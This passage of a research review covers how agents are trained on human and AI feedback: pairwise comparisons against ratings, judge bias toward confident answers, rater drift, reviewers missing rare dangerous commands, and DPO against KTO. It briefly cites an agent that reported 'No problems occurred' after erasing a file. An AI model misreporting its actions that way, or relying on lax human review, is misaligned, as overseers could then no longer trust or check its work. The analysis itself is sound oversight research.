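Many apparent contradictions in comparisons are harmless. Wang and colleagues found at least one contradiction in 7–32% of sets of four answers, depending on the judge. Most involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A sensible manager comparing archiving plans that take 10, 11 and 12 minutes could produce this pattern if she notices a difference of two minutes but not of one.

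Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, separated real cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, from contradictions caused by ties. They had six small AI judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. The rate of real cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets, while these contradictions affected 4–29% of triads. Their method probably hides some cycles, because it records a tie whenever a judge's choice changes with the order of the texts.

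The judges reversed their choices mostly when the two texts were similar in quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality and for 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, archiving at −2 should win 95% of comparisons with deleting at −5, so a judge that prefers deleting has probably made a mistake. If two archiving plans differ by only 0.1, either choice is almost equally likely, so a reversal is weak evidence about the judge's reliability.

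A judge's overall consistency therefore doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is. Brocai and Becker measured how well each judge reproduced the human ranking of the texts. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Twelve is a small sample, but a simulation supports the finding. Among simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of comparisons, those that made their errors on pairs far apart produced much worse rankings. A developer choosing a judge for a database agent should therefore test it on pairs in which one action is disastrous, and give less weight to its choices between two good plans.

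### Feedback for simulated robots

Shah and colleagues measured the noise in numerical scores but did not test good/bad labels. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such labels against pairwise comparisons. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes labelling clips of a simulated robot good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. The robot had to run, swim or do a backflip, depending on the task. People judged clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories.

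Participants gave 14 labels a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took 62% longer than a label. For the running robot, it took more than twice as long, mainly because the clips in a pair often looked alike. But each comparison covers two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4 against 14). Which format is better depends on how much the learner gains from each judgement.

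In the running and swimming tasks, robots trained on labels did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. This is only weak evidence that labels are better, because each task had just seven people and some individual results were very poor. Participants found comparing more demanding and felt less successful at it, but they liked the two formats equally. The study didn't check whether anyone would label the same clip the same way twice, and White and colleagues note that tired or inattentive raters could be inconsistent.

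Two levels may also be too few. When one of the researchers rated the running robot on scales with two to eight levels, the robot learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. This test used a single rater and three training runs per scale.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose the number of levels. Eight participants rated 100 segments in one or both of two robot tasks and used between 4 and 12 levels. Some put only one segment in a level. Their method, R4, takes one segment from each level, predicts a score for each, and adjusts the reward model until the scores match the order of the levels. Robots trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with White and colleagues' method on the same human ratings.

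R4 uses only the order of the rating levels, so it can handle raters who divide the scale differently. But it discards some of the information in their ratings, so the reward model doesn't learn the zero point, just as it wouldn't from comparisons.

R4 also matched or beat several methods that learn from comparisons, but only in tests with simulated feedback. In those tests, one comparison counted as one rating, although a person would have to watch two segments to compare them and only one to rate it. The eight participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7, but they did not try comparisons, so this doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing.

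Metz and colleagues used simulated feedback to test a wider range of formats. They trained reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of feedback on groups of similar situations. They used each reward model to train agents in ten simulated environments, including robots and motorway driving. Other formats often matched or beat comparisons, and feedback on groups of situations generally did best. Adding noise made reward models trained on ratings or comparisons noticeably less accurate, while those trained on scores for groups of situations held up better.

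Combining all six formats worked as well as the best single format in one robot task, but no better than average in another. All the feedback came from the environments' true rewards, with noise added to those rewards, so the simulated raters had none of the biases that affect people in one format more than another. The simulation also left out comparisons between segments of nearly equal reward, where people are least consistent.

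### When an AI judge prefers the more confident answer

The clearest evidence that the format matters for AI judges comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had another model rewrite answers that a judge had ranked below a rival, making them sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and then asked the judge again. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two, but in 9% when the judge scored each from 1 to 7. The four judges were open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and the larger ones were not consistently less affected by the rewrites.

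A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that scoring is better, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never reverse anything. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also used tasks with three formatting instructions that a program could check. In both formats, judges usually recognised that an answer was worse when it broke one or more instructions. Rewriting the worse answer to be more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores.

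When two answers followed every instruction equally well, the judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. They apparently relied on style to pick a winner. A judge might therefore prefer a confident but false report, like that of the agent that wrote "No problems occurred" after erasing a file, to a more cautious one.

Research on search engines had suggested the opposite, that AI judges are better at relative judgements. In *pointwise* scoring, a judge sees one search result at a time and scores its relevance. In *listwise* ranking, it sees several and puts them in order. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, found that much of ranking's advantage came from comparing it with scores on very coarse scales. They measured the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1. Averaged over ten public datasets, GPT-4o's results were:

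| Method | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Two-point scale | 0.527 |
| Three-point scale | 0.558 |
| Five-point scale | 0.568 |
| Seven-point scale | 0.574 |
| Eleven-point scale | 0.571 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 |

Adding a middle level closed more than half of the gap between two-point scores and ranking. Across four AI judges and the ten datasets, ranking was significantly better than eleven-point scoring in only 9 of 40 cases. But on two private datasets of tax and accounting documents, which the judges could not have seen in training, ranking was significantly better for every judge, though usually by a small margin.

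Seeing the alternatives did not reliably improve the judges' scores. Godfrey and colleagues also tried two ways of having the judges score and rank a list at the same time. In 17 of 40 cases, both ways made the scores significantly worse at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and at least one way made them better in only 10. If the same is true of agents' actions, a developer who wants to know whether a plan is acceptable should have the judge score it alone, even if another judge later ranks it against other plans. The judges in both studies date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

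### Judging long transcripts

Most of this evidence comes from short texts and robot clips lasting a few seconds, while an agent's transcript can contain hundreds of commands and results. A person comparing two short answers can look back and forth between them. By the end of a second long transcript, she may remember only a general impression of the first, which makes her comparison more like two separate ratings.

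One of the main advantages of comparisons is that a rater's mood cancels out when it affects both impressions equally. This advantage could disappear if she reads one transcript before lunch and the other after it, because her mood may change in between.

A person labelling one transcript has less to remember than a person comparing two, but can still miss a destructive command among 200 harmless ones. An AI judge can process both transcripts together, but comparing them roughly doubles the text it must read, and it may still favour the agent with the more confident final report.

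Developers can measure some kinds of inconsistency even when an action is irreversible. They can show the transcript of a deletion to the same manager a week later to measure self-agreement, or to three other managers to measure agreement between raters, as long as it ends at the same point each time and leaves out anything that happened afterwards. Checking agreement between formats takes at least two outcomes from the same situation, and checking for cycles takes three, but an irreversible action leaves only one.

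## How the standard for "good" moves over time

A manager who labels a transcript "bad" in January and "good" in June may have made a random mistake, or she may have become more lenient. The second is an example of *calibration drift*, a change in a rater's threshold for "good" while the things she judges stay the same. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a developer collects many labels, but drift pushes all her labels in one direction, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the error.

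### A rising approval rate without any improvement

Suppose the quality of an agent's actions follows a normal distribution with an average of μ and a standard deviation of 1. The manager says "good" whenever an action's quality is above her threshold t. The share of actions she approves is then

share labelled "good" = Φ(μ − t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In January, μ and t are both 0, so she approves 50% of actions. By June she has grown used to the agent, and her threshold has fallen to −0.5. The agent behaves exactly as before, but she now approves Φ(0.5) = 69% of its actions. The extra 19% have a quality between −0.5 and 0, and she would have rejected them in January.

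A learner with a fixed threshold will estimate that the agent has improved by half a standard deviation. The labels can't correct this mistake, because they depend only on μ − t. If the developer changed the agent's behavior during the spring, for example so that it archives records without asking, training will attribute the higher approval rate to the new behavior and reinforce that behavior.

A rising standard hides real progress. If the agent improves by half a standard deviation and the manager's threshold rises by the same amount, she still approves 50% of its actions. Chen and colleagues' chatbot voters also became harder to please over time.

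A change in the manager's threshold, like a passing mood, cancels when she compares two actions at one sitting, because the same t is subtracted from the quality of both. It doesn't cancel when the developer compares her January label for deletion with her June label for archiving, because she gave them under different thresholds. A change in her priorities doesn't cancel even when she compares the actions directly. If she now cares more about speed than about recovering old records, she may reverse her preference.

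Comparisons can also show steady progress in an agent that nobody should use. Suppose a developer releases four versions of an agent, with qualities of −5, −4, −3 and −2 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each version beats the previous one 73% of the time, and the fourth beats the first 95% of the time. A manager with a threshold of 0 would call the four versions' work "good" only 0.7%, 2%, 5% and 12% of the time. But if her threshold had fallen to −3 by the fourth version, she would call its work "good" 73% of the time. Her labels and comparisons would then both suggest success, although the company would be better off without the agent.

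### Telling a moved threshold from lost attention

A manager who lets more bad actions through may have become more lenient or may have stopped reading carefully. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these explanations. Each action gives her an impression of how bad it is. Unacceptable actions seem worse on average than acceptable ones, but the impressions overlap. Her *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages. Her *criterion*, c, reflects how bad an action must seem before she objects, so a lower acceptance threshold means a higher criterion.

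Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, calculate both from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The hit rate is the share of unacceptable actions the manager rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions she rejects. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations, as in Thurstone's law. The table shows two ways her hit rate could fall from 84% to 69%.

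| | Unacceptable actions rejected | Acceptable actions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if she is more lenient | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, if she is less attentive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The developer can't tell from the hit rate alone which of these has happened. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this criticism of research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In many experiments, people detected fewer targets as time passed, and researchers blamed failing attention without measuring the criterion separately.

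False alarms can distinguish the two explanations only if they are common enough to fall noticeably. A manager who rejects almost no acceptable actions at the start has little room to reject fewer. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review, describes how Thomson and colleagues addressed this problem in a study where people watched for words naming four-legged animals. One group also saw a few names of other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. By comparing responses to these lures and to the targets, the researchers found that people became more reluctant to respond over time, but no worse at telling the two apart. A developer could similarly have raters review some acceptable actions that are easy to mistake for bad ones, such as an agent deleting a temporary copy of the customer table.

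The cause of the decline determines whether the developer can repair the labels. If the manager's threshold has moved, the developer can estimate the shift and adjust the labels for it. That adjustment doesn't help if she never noticed the delete command, because her label then contains no information about it.

### When bad actions become rare

A manager sees fewer bad actions as an agent improves. Two groups of experiments make opposite predictions about how this will affect her.

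Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture didn't change how they judged the dots.

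Six further experiments tested how robust the shift was. It still occurred when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, when the change was sudden, and when they told students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not weaken the shift, but the payment did.

The last experiment was the closest to reviewing an agent. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One of these would have given people a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause it. By analogy, a manager who no longer sees wiped tables may start to call an agent's untidy log "bad". The agent would then appear to have stopped improving because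 her threshold had risen.

Levari and colleagues also found that when blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue. A manager whose agent gets worse may therefore become more lenient, so her labels would understate the decline.

Research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss harms when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for dangerous objects in simulated luggage. Reducing the share of bags that held a dangerous object from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of those objects that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

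Experts make the same error at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they read the same scans in a set where cancer was common.

People are most likely to miss very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one deletion in 1,000 destroyed a needed record, those deletions would fall in the second group. If a rater recognised only 27% of them, a developer would need about 11,100 labels for a 95% chance that the rater flags at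 least one, compared with about 3,150 if the rater missed only 5%.

People doing search tasks sometimes miss a target because they have gotten into the habit of pressing "no" and press it before they register the target. They can often catch this mistake if the experiment lets them correct their last answer. A manager who approves a deletion by reflex cannot correct the mistake once the agent has carried it out.

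Most of the effect in search tasks comes from a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. The true average shift may be smaller, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, which can be a sign of publication bias.

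### Why feedback changes the direction

The two groups of experiments may differ mainly in whether people found out if they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in their main analysis did the task once with a right-or-wrong message after each answer and once without. When blue became rare, they called fewer dots blue if they got the messages, as in the search studies, and more if they didn't, as Levari's students had. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

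Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate by saying it more readily. With feedback, people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots aren't blue, and they become more cautious about saying "blue".

Feedback doesn't explain every result. In several recent search studies that Caruso and colleagues review, withholding feedback removed the reluctance to report rare targets but didn't make people more willing than usual to report them. Fingerprint examiners who received no feedback showed no shift in either direction. Another possible cause, which Albrecht and Spektor discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), is that people judge each item against recent ones. They cite a later experiment by Levari in which the widening shrank or disappeared when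 the rare category included more extreme examples. A few severe failures among the transcripts might therefore stop a manager from treating minor faults as serious.

AI judges may not drift the way people do. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare. On a test set where that category was rare, the network correctly identified only 61% of the rare items and 100% of the common ones. It had learned from correct answers, so its result resembles that of people who receive feedback. The network was far simpler than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about AI judges.

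As an agent makes fewer mistakes, the likely direction of drift in a rater's standard depends on how the rater works. A contractor who reads short summaries of what the agent did, and never learns whether her labels were right, is in much the same position as Levari's students, so we would expect her to become stricter about borderline actions.

A manager who approves commands one by one is closer to a luggage screener, since she has to spot a dangerous detail in a long line of text. If she blocks a harmless command, she soon finds out because the work stalls, but the damage from approving a harmful one may not appear for months. Most of the mistakes she hears about will therefore be unnecessary rejections, which should make her more lenient.

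Both predictions extrapolate from laboratory tasks, and both shifts could happen in the same person. The manager could become fussier about untidy logs while missing more of the rare destructive commands, so her overall approval rate might hardly change.

### How people review a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are probably safe and routine, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they clearly don't approve everything by habit, though they may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they see a danger. A plan is also a larger and less frequent decision, and users review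 it while the alternatives are still open.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

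Approvals like these would make poor desirability labels. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones. An approved command would then have a 0.89 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, so the learner would gain almost no information from the approval. A rejection would raise the chance to about 4.5 in 1,000, but nearly all rejected commands would still be harmless. This calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes two groups of people, and the 3% is the rejection rate for all prompts in ordinary use.

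The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect leniency, inattention or both. If testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts at the start and only became more lenient, that rate should have fallen to about 0.5%. If they only became worse at recognising danger, it should not have fallen. Anthropic did not publish the testers' rejection rates for harmless prompts, so we can't tell from its figures which explanation is right.

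Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early-session and late-session figures come from different people and do not measure how any one person's judgement changed. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start.

The setting could have biased the results in either direction. Testers may have been less careful because none of their own work was at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a product to support, and published the figures when announcing that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking users to approve each action.

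### Measuring drift with repeated items

A developer can detect drift with *anchor items*, which are recorded trajectories that raters label again in every period. Levari and colleagues used a similar design to prepare their research proposals. Each of 361 online raters judged 76 proposals, including 15 that everyone judged, and the raters agreed closely on those 15. Anchor items let a developer compare months in the same way that the shared proposals let the researchers compare raters.

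Most of the anchors should be borderline cases, because a rater will label an obviously good or bad action the same way even if her threshold moves a little. The set also needs some clearly harmful actions and some harmless ones that resemble them, so that the developer can calculate sensitivity as well as the criterion. The developer should mix the anchors randomly into new work without telling raters which items are anchors. The developer needs about 100 anchor labels in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 69% approval.

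The correction is simple if the anchors are typical of the agent's work. Suppose the manager approved 50% of both anchors and new actions in January, and in June she approves 69% of the anchors and 84% of the new actions. On a normal curve, her approval has risen by 0.5 standard deviations for the anchors and 1 for the new actions. The anchors have not changed, so half of the apparent improvement in the new actions is drift in her standard. At her January standard, she would have approved 69% of the new actions.

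With several raters, the developer can estimate a separate threshold for each rater in each period:

log-odds of "good" = quality of the action − threshold of this rater in this period.

The calculation must hold the anchors' quality fixed, because otherwise the developer couldn't distinguish a change in a rater's threshold from an improvement in every action. Levari and colleagues analysed their data in a similar way, giving each participant a separate starting threshold and rate of change. When a rater has labelled only a few anchors, the developer can pull the estimate for that rater towards the average for all raters, so that two or three odd answers don't look like a large shift.

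The learner uses these thresholds to interpret the labels, so a "good" from a lenient month counts as weaker evidence than a "good" from a strict one. (KTO, a method for training on single labels, also has a moving reference point, but it moves with the model's own outputs rather than with the rater.) The correction puts every label on the January standard, but that standard may itself be wrong, so the developer still has to find the zero point.

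Anchor transcripts become less useful over time because raters begin to recognise them and because old transcripts look dated once the agent has new tools. The developer can replace a quarter of the anchors each period and have raters label the new ones alongside the old, so that successive periods share some items.

### Rotating raters and comparing across periods

A change of raters can look like drift. Suppose a strict rater with a threshold of 0 labels all of January's actions, and a lenient one with a threshold of −0.5 labels all of June's. Approvals rise from 50% to 69% although neither rater's threshold has changed. If each rater instead labels half of each month's actions, the approval rate is about 60% in both months.

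Rotating raters does not correct drift that they all share, and raters carry their habits with them. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one block of images still affected decisions in later blocks. When a rater moves from a queue full of failures to one with hardly any, her first labels may still reflect the old queue. The developer could start each new queue with anchors to see how far her threshold has carried over.

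Occasional comparisons can link the periods directly. The developer pairs transcripts of similar tasks from January and June and shows them to a rater in random order, without dates. The rater's current threshold for "good" again has no effect, because it applies equally to both transcripts. The June transcript should win half the time if the agent hasn't changed, and about 64% of the time if it has improved by half a standard deviation. An accurate judge would need about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

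Comparing pairs of transcripts works for irreversible actions because nobody has to repeat the actions. But the paired transcripts start from different situations, so the developer should choose them at random from the same kinds of task.

### Keeping raters attentive

None of these methods identifies a harmful command that a rater missed. Regular summaries of her performance may help her notice more. Robison and colleagues had 595 students pick out zeros from similar-looking letters in five blocks over nine minutes. Some students learned their accuracy after each block, and the others only had a break of the same length. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without the summaries and by 0.03 with them. A developer could give raters similar summaries of their accuracy on anchors with known answers.

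Summaries of feedback may be safer than feedback after every answer. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback was associated with a greater reluctance to report rare targets, while summaries had no reliable effect on that reluctance. However, all their evidence on summaries came from one publication.

Another approach is to make harmful actions temporarily common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also caused more false alarms, which can be a serious problem in medicine. A false alarm about a deletion often only delays it, so better detection may be worth the extra false alarms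 when an action is irreversible and can wait.

Planting harmful examples may be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan. But a second reviewer isn't enough if both approve by habit. If each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop only about 25%.

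## How a model is trained on labels that have no partner

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons. It can't learn from a label on a single output, because its formula contains an unknown quantity that cancels only when one output's score is subtracted from another's. Methods for single labels have to estimate or replace that quantity. This choice affects whether an agent learns to avoid harmful actions or only to prefer actions that are less harmful than usual.

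### Why DPO needs two outputs

DPO starts by freezing a copy of the model, called the *reference model*. Let π(A) be the chance that the policy in training produces output A in some situation, and π_ref(A) the chance that the reference model does. For a pair in which A beat B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the curve in the Bradley–Terry model. Training lowers the loss by making A more likely and B less likely than they were under the reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

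Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, explain why B is necessary. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward r without moving far from the reference model. The best such policy is

π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities in that situation add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(A) = β × log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + β × log Z.

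Z is the same for every output in a situation, so it cancels when DPO subtracts B's reward from A's. With only one output, β × log Z remains, and calculating it requires knowing the reward of every possible output. This term adds the same constant to every score in the situation, and comparisons cannot determine such a constant.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, step by step

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the missing output with an average. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is named after the psychologists whose *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO processes each labelled example in five steps.

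1. **Score the output.** The score is r = log(π/π_ref), the log-ratio that also appears in DPO. It is 0 if training has not changed the output's probability and 0.69 if training has doubled it. For an agent, π is the probability of everything it wrote in the trajectory, and the developer leaves out the database's replies.
2. **Find the reference point, z0.** This is the average score of the outputs that the current policy would produce in the same situation.
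3. **Compare the two.** The value of a desirable output is v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z0)), and the value of an undesirable one is v = λ_U × σ(β(z0 − r)).
4. **Set the weights.** λ_D and λ_U determine how much each desirable and undesirable example counts. Both are 1 by default, so KTO treats gains and losses alike unless the developer changes them.
5. **Calculate the loss.** It is λ_D − v for a desirable output and λ_U − v for an undesirable one, averaged over the examples.

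Generating new outputs to find z0 would be slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the output that belongs to another prompt, averages the scores of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. The result serves as z0 for every example in the batch. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time, because smaller batches give a poor estimate of z0.

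Suppose the customer-records agent has only four possible trajectories. Training has already changed its behaviour a little, and the next batch contains one trajectory labelled "good", in which the agent asked the manager, and one labelled "bad", in which it deleted the records. Both weights and β are 1. A β of 0.1 is more common, but 1 makes the changes easy to see.

| Trajectory | Reference model | Policy before the update | Score r | Label | Value v | Loss | Policy after the update |
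|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 10% | 20% | 0.69 | Good | 0.66 | 0.34 | 26% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 10% | 0 | – | – | – | 10% |
| Archive | 30% | 30% | 0 | – | – | – | 31% |
| Delete | 50% | 40% | −0.22 | Bad | 0.57 | 0.43 | 33% |

The exact z0 is 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.05. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 on the sum of the two losses. The agent now asks more often and deletes less often. Although nobody has labelled archiving, the agent also archives slightly more often because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

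### Does the zero point survive?

An output's score rises above z0 when training favours it more than the policy's average output. KTO therefore measures each trajectory against what the agent usually does, and not against doing nothing. But z0 turns out to control only the strength of each update. If raters call an action "good" with probability p, the average push on its log-probability is

β × σ(β(r − z0)) × σ(β(z0 − r)) × [pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U].

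Everything before the square bracket is positive, so the bracket determines the direction. KTO makes the action more likely when

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

This is the rule for when an agent should act, with the two weights replacing the reward for a good action and the penalty for a bad one. With equal weights, KTO encourages any action that raters are more likely than not to call good. It therefore keeps whatever information the labels contain about the zero point, but it also reproduces the errors of raters who are too lenient or too strict.

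With equal weights, KTO makes an action more likely if raters label it "good" more than 50% of the time. Unequal weights move that threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO generally works best when λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. Suppose 923 of 1,000 labels are "good", as in the earlier example of a rater with a 5% error rate. Exact balance then requires λ_U to be about 12 times λ_D, which raises the threshold to 92.3%, the share of "good" labels in the whole dataset. Balancing lowers the threshold for a bad agent. If only 20% of its labels are "good", the threshold falls to 20%, and KTO will encourage an action that raters reject 70% of the time.

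For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight, but this can make the model perform worse. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a method built on KTO. When they raised the weight on failed programs from 1 to 2.5, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of hard programming problems, fell from 12.7% to 4.9%. They suspect that training focused too much on avoiding failures and too little on reinforcing successes. This was a single run on code, but it suggests that even if a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a developer can't simply set λ_U to 99.

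Labels can still show that two actions are both bad, which a comparison between them can't. Suppose an agent archives and deletes 40% of the time each, and asks or does nothing 10% of the time each. Archiving and deleting are both harmful, but archiving is less so. One DPO update on "archive beat delete", with the same settings as before, raises archiving to 60%. One KTO update with both actions labelled "bad" lowers each to 39% and raises asking and doing nothing to 11% each. The KTO steps are small, but they keep making the harmful actions less likely as long as raters keep rejecting both.

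This advantage depends on where the labels come from. If a developer gives Hugging Face's trainer pairs, the trainer labels every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. Archiving then becomes "good" because it beat deletion, and the KTO update raises it to 50%. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same conversion in most of their experiments and called it naive.

The flat ends of the value curve create another risk. KTO learns most from outputs that score near z0 and almost nothing from those far above or below it. With β at 0.1, a bad trajectory that scores 60 above z0 gets about 1% of the push it would get at z0. DPO pushes almost twice as hard on a pair that it has wrong by 60 as on an undecided pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in KTO's small updates on such examples, because an example that conflicts strongly with everything else is often mislabelled. They also warn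 that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. If 999 harmless deletions have taught an agent to delete confidently, KTO may treat the one deletion that destroyed a needed invoice as it would a mislabelled example, and barely change the agent's behavior.

### KTO against DPO in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example, so KTO received the same outputs as DPO but without the pairing. GPT-4 judged the results. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better on the three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions.

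The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained with DPO solved 40.0% of them, and the same model trained with KTO solved 53.5%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the scores were almost identical (58.2% and 58.6%). Removing the reference point z0 lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on a test of reasoning, so it helps training even though it doesn't determine the direction of the updates.

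These examples still came from pairs, which might have helped KTO, so the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, leaving most of the undesirable ones without a partner. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO. In another test, they kept only one output for each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. This is good evidence that KTO can work without pairs, but only weak evidence that it is better than DPO, because the margins of error are nearly four points each and overlap.

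Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to perform better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may then ignore difficult examples that are correct. They expect KTO to perform better when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer archiving to deleting, and the reference model deletes four times as often as it archives. With β at 1, the ideal DPO policy would still delete 73% of the time, while the ideal KTO policy would always archive. The gap is this large because a β of 1 keeps the DPO policy close to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the ideal DPO policy would archive 94% of the time.

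### Later comparisons

Other researchers have found KTO less impressive. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking depends on model size. On a model with 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. On a smaller model, KTO led by 51.2% to 49.1%, but DPO's results could vary by about two points between random seeds. Supervised fine-tuning beat both on the smaller model and lost to both on the larger one.

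The comparison by Nechnech and colleagues is the fairest recent test for a developer with unpaired labels because DPO and KTO drew on the same candidate programs. A model wrote eight programs for each programming problem. The researchers tested them and kept at most one passing and one failing program. DPO could use a problem only if it had both, while KTO could also use a lone pass or a lone failure. The table gives the share of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

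| Model | BigCodeBench Hard: before, DPO, KTO | LiveCodeBench: before, DPO, KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.4%, 5.4%, 6.1% | 5.2%, 5.6%, 5.2% |
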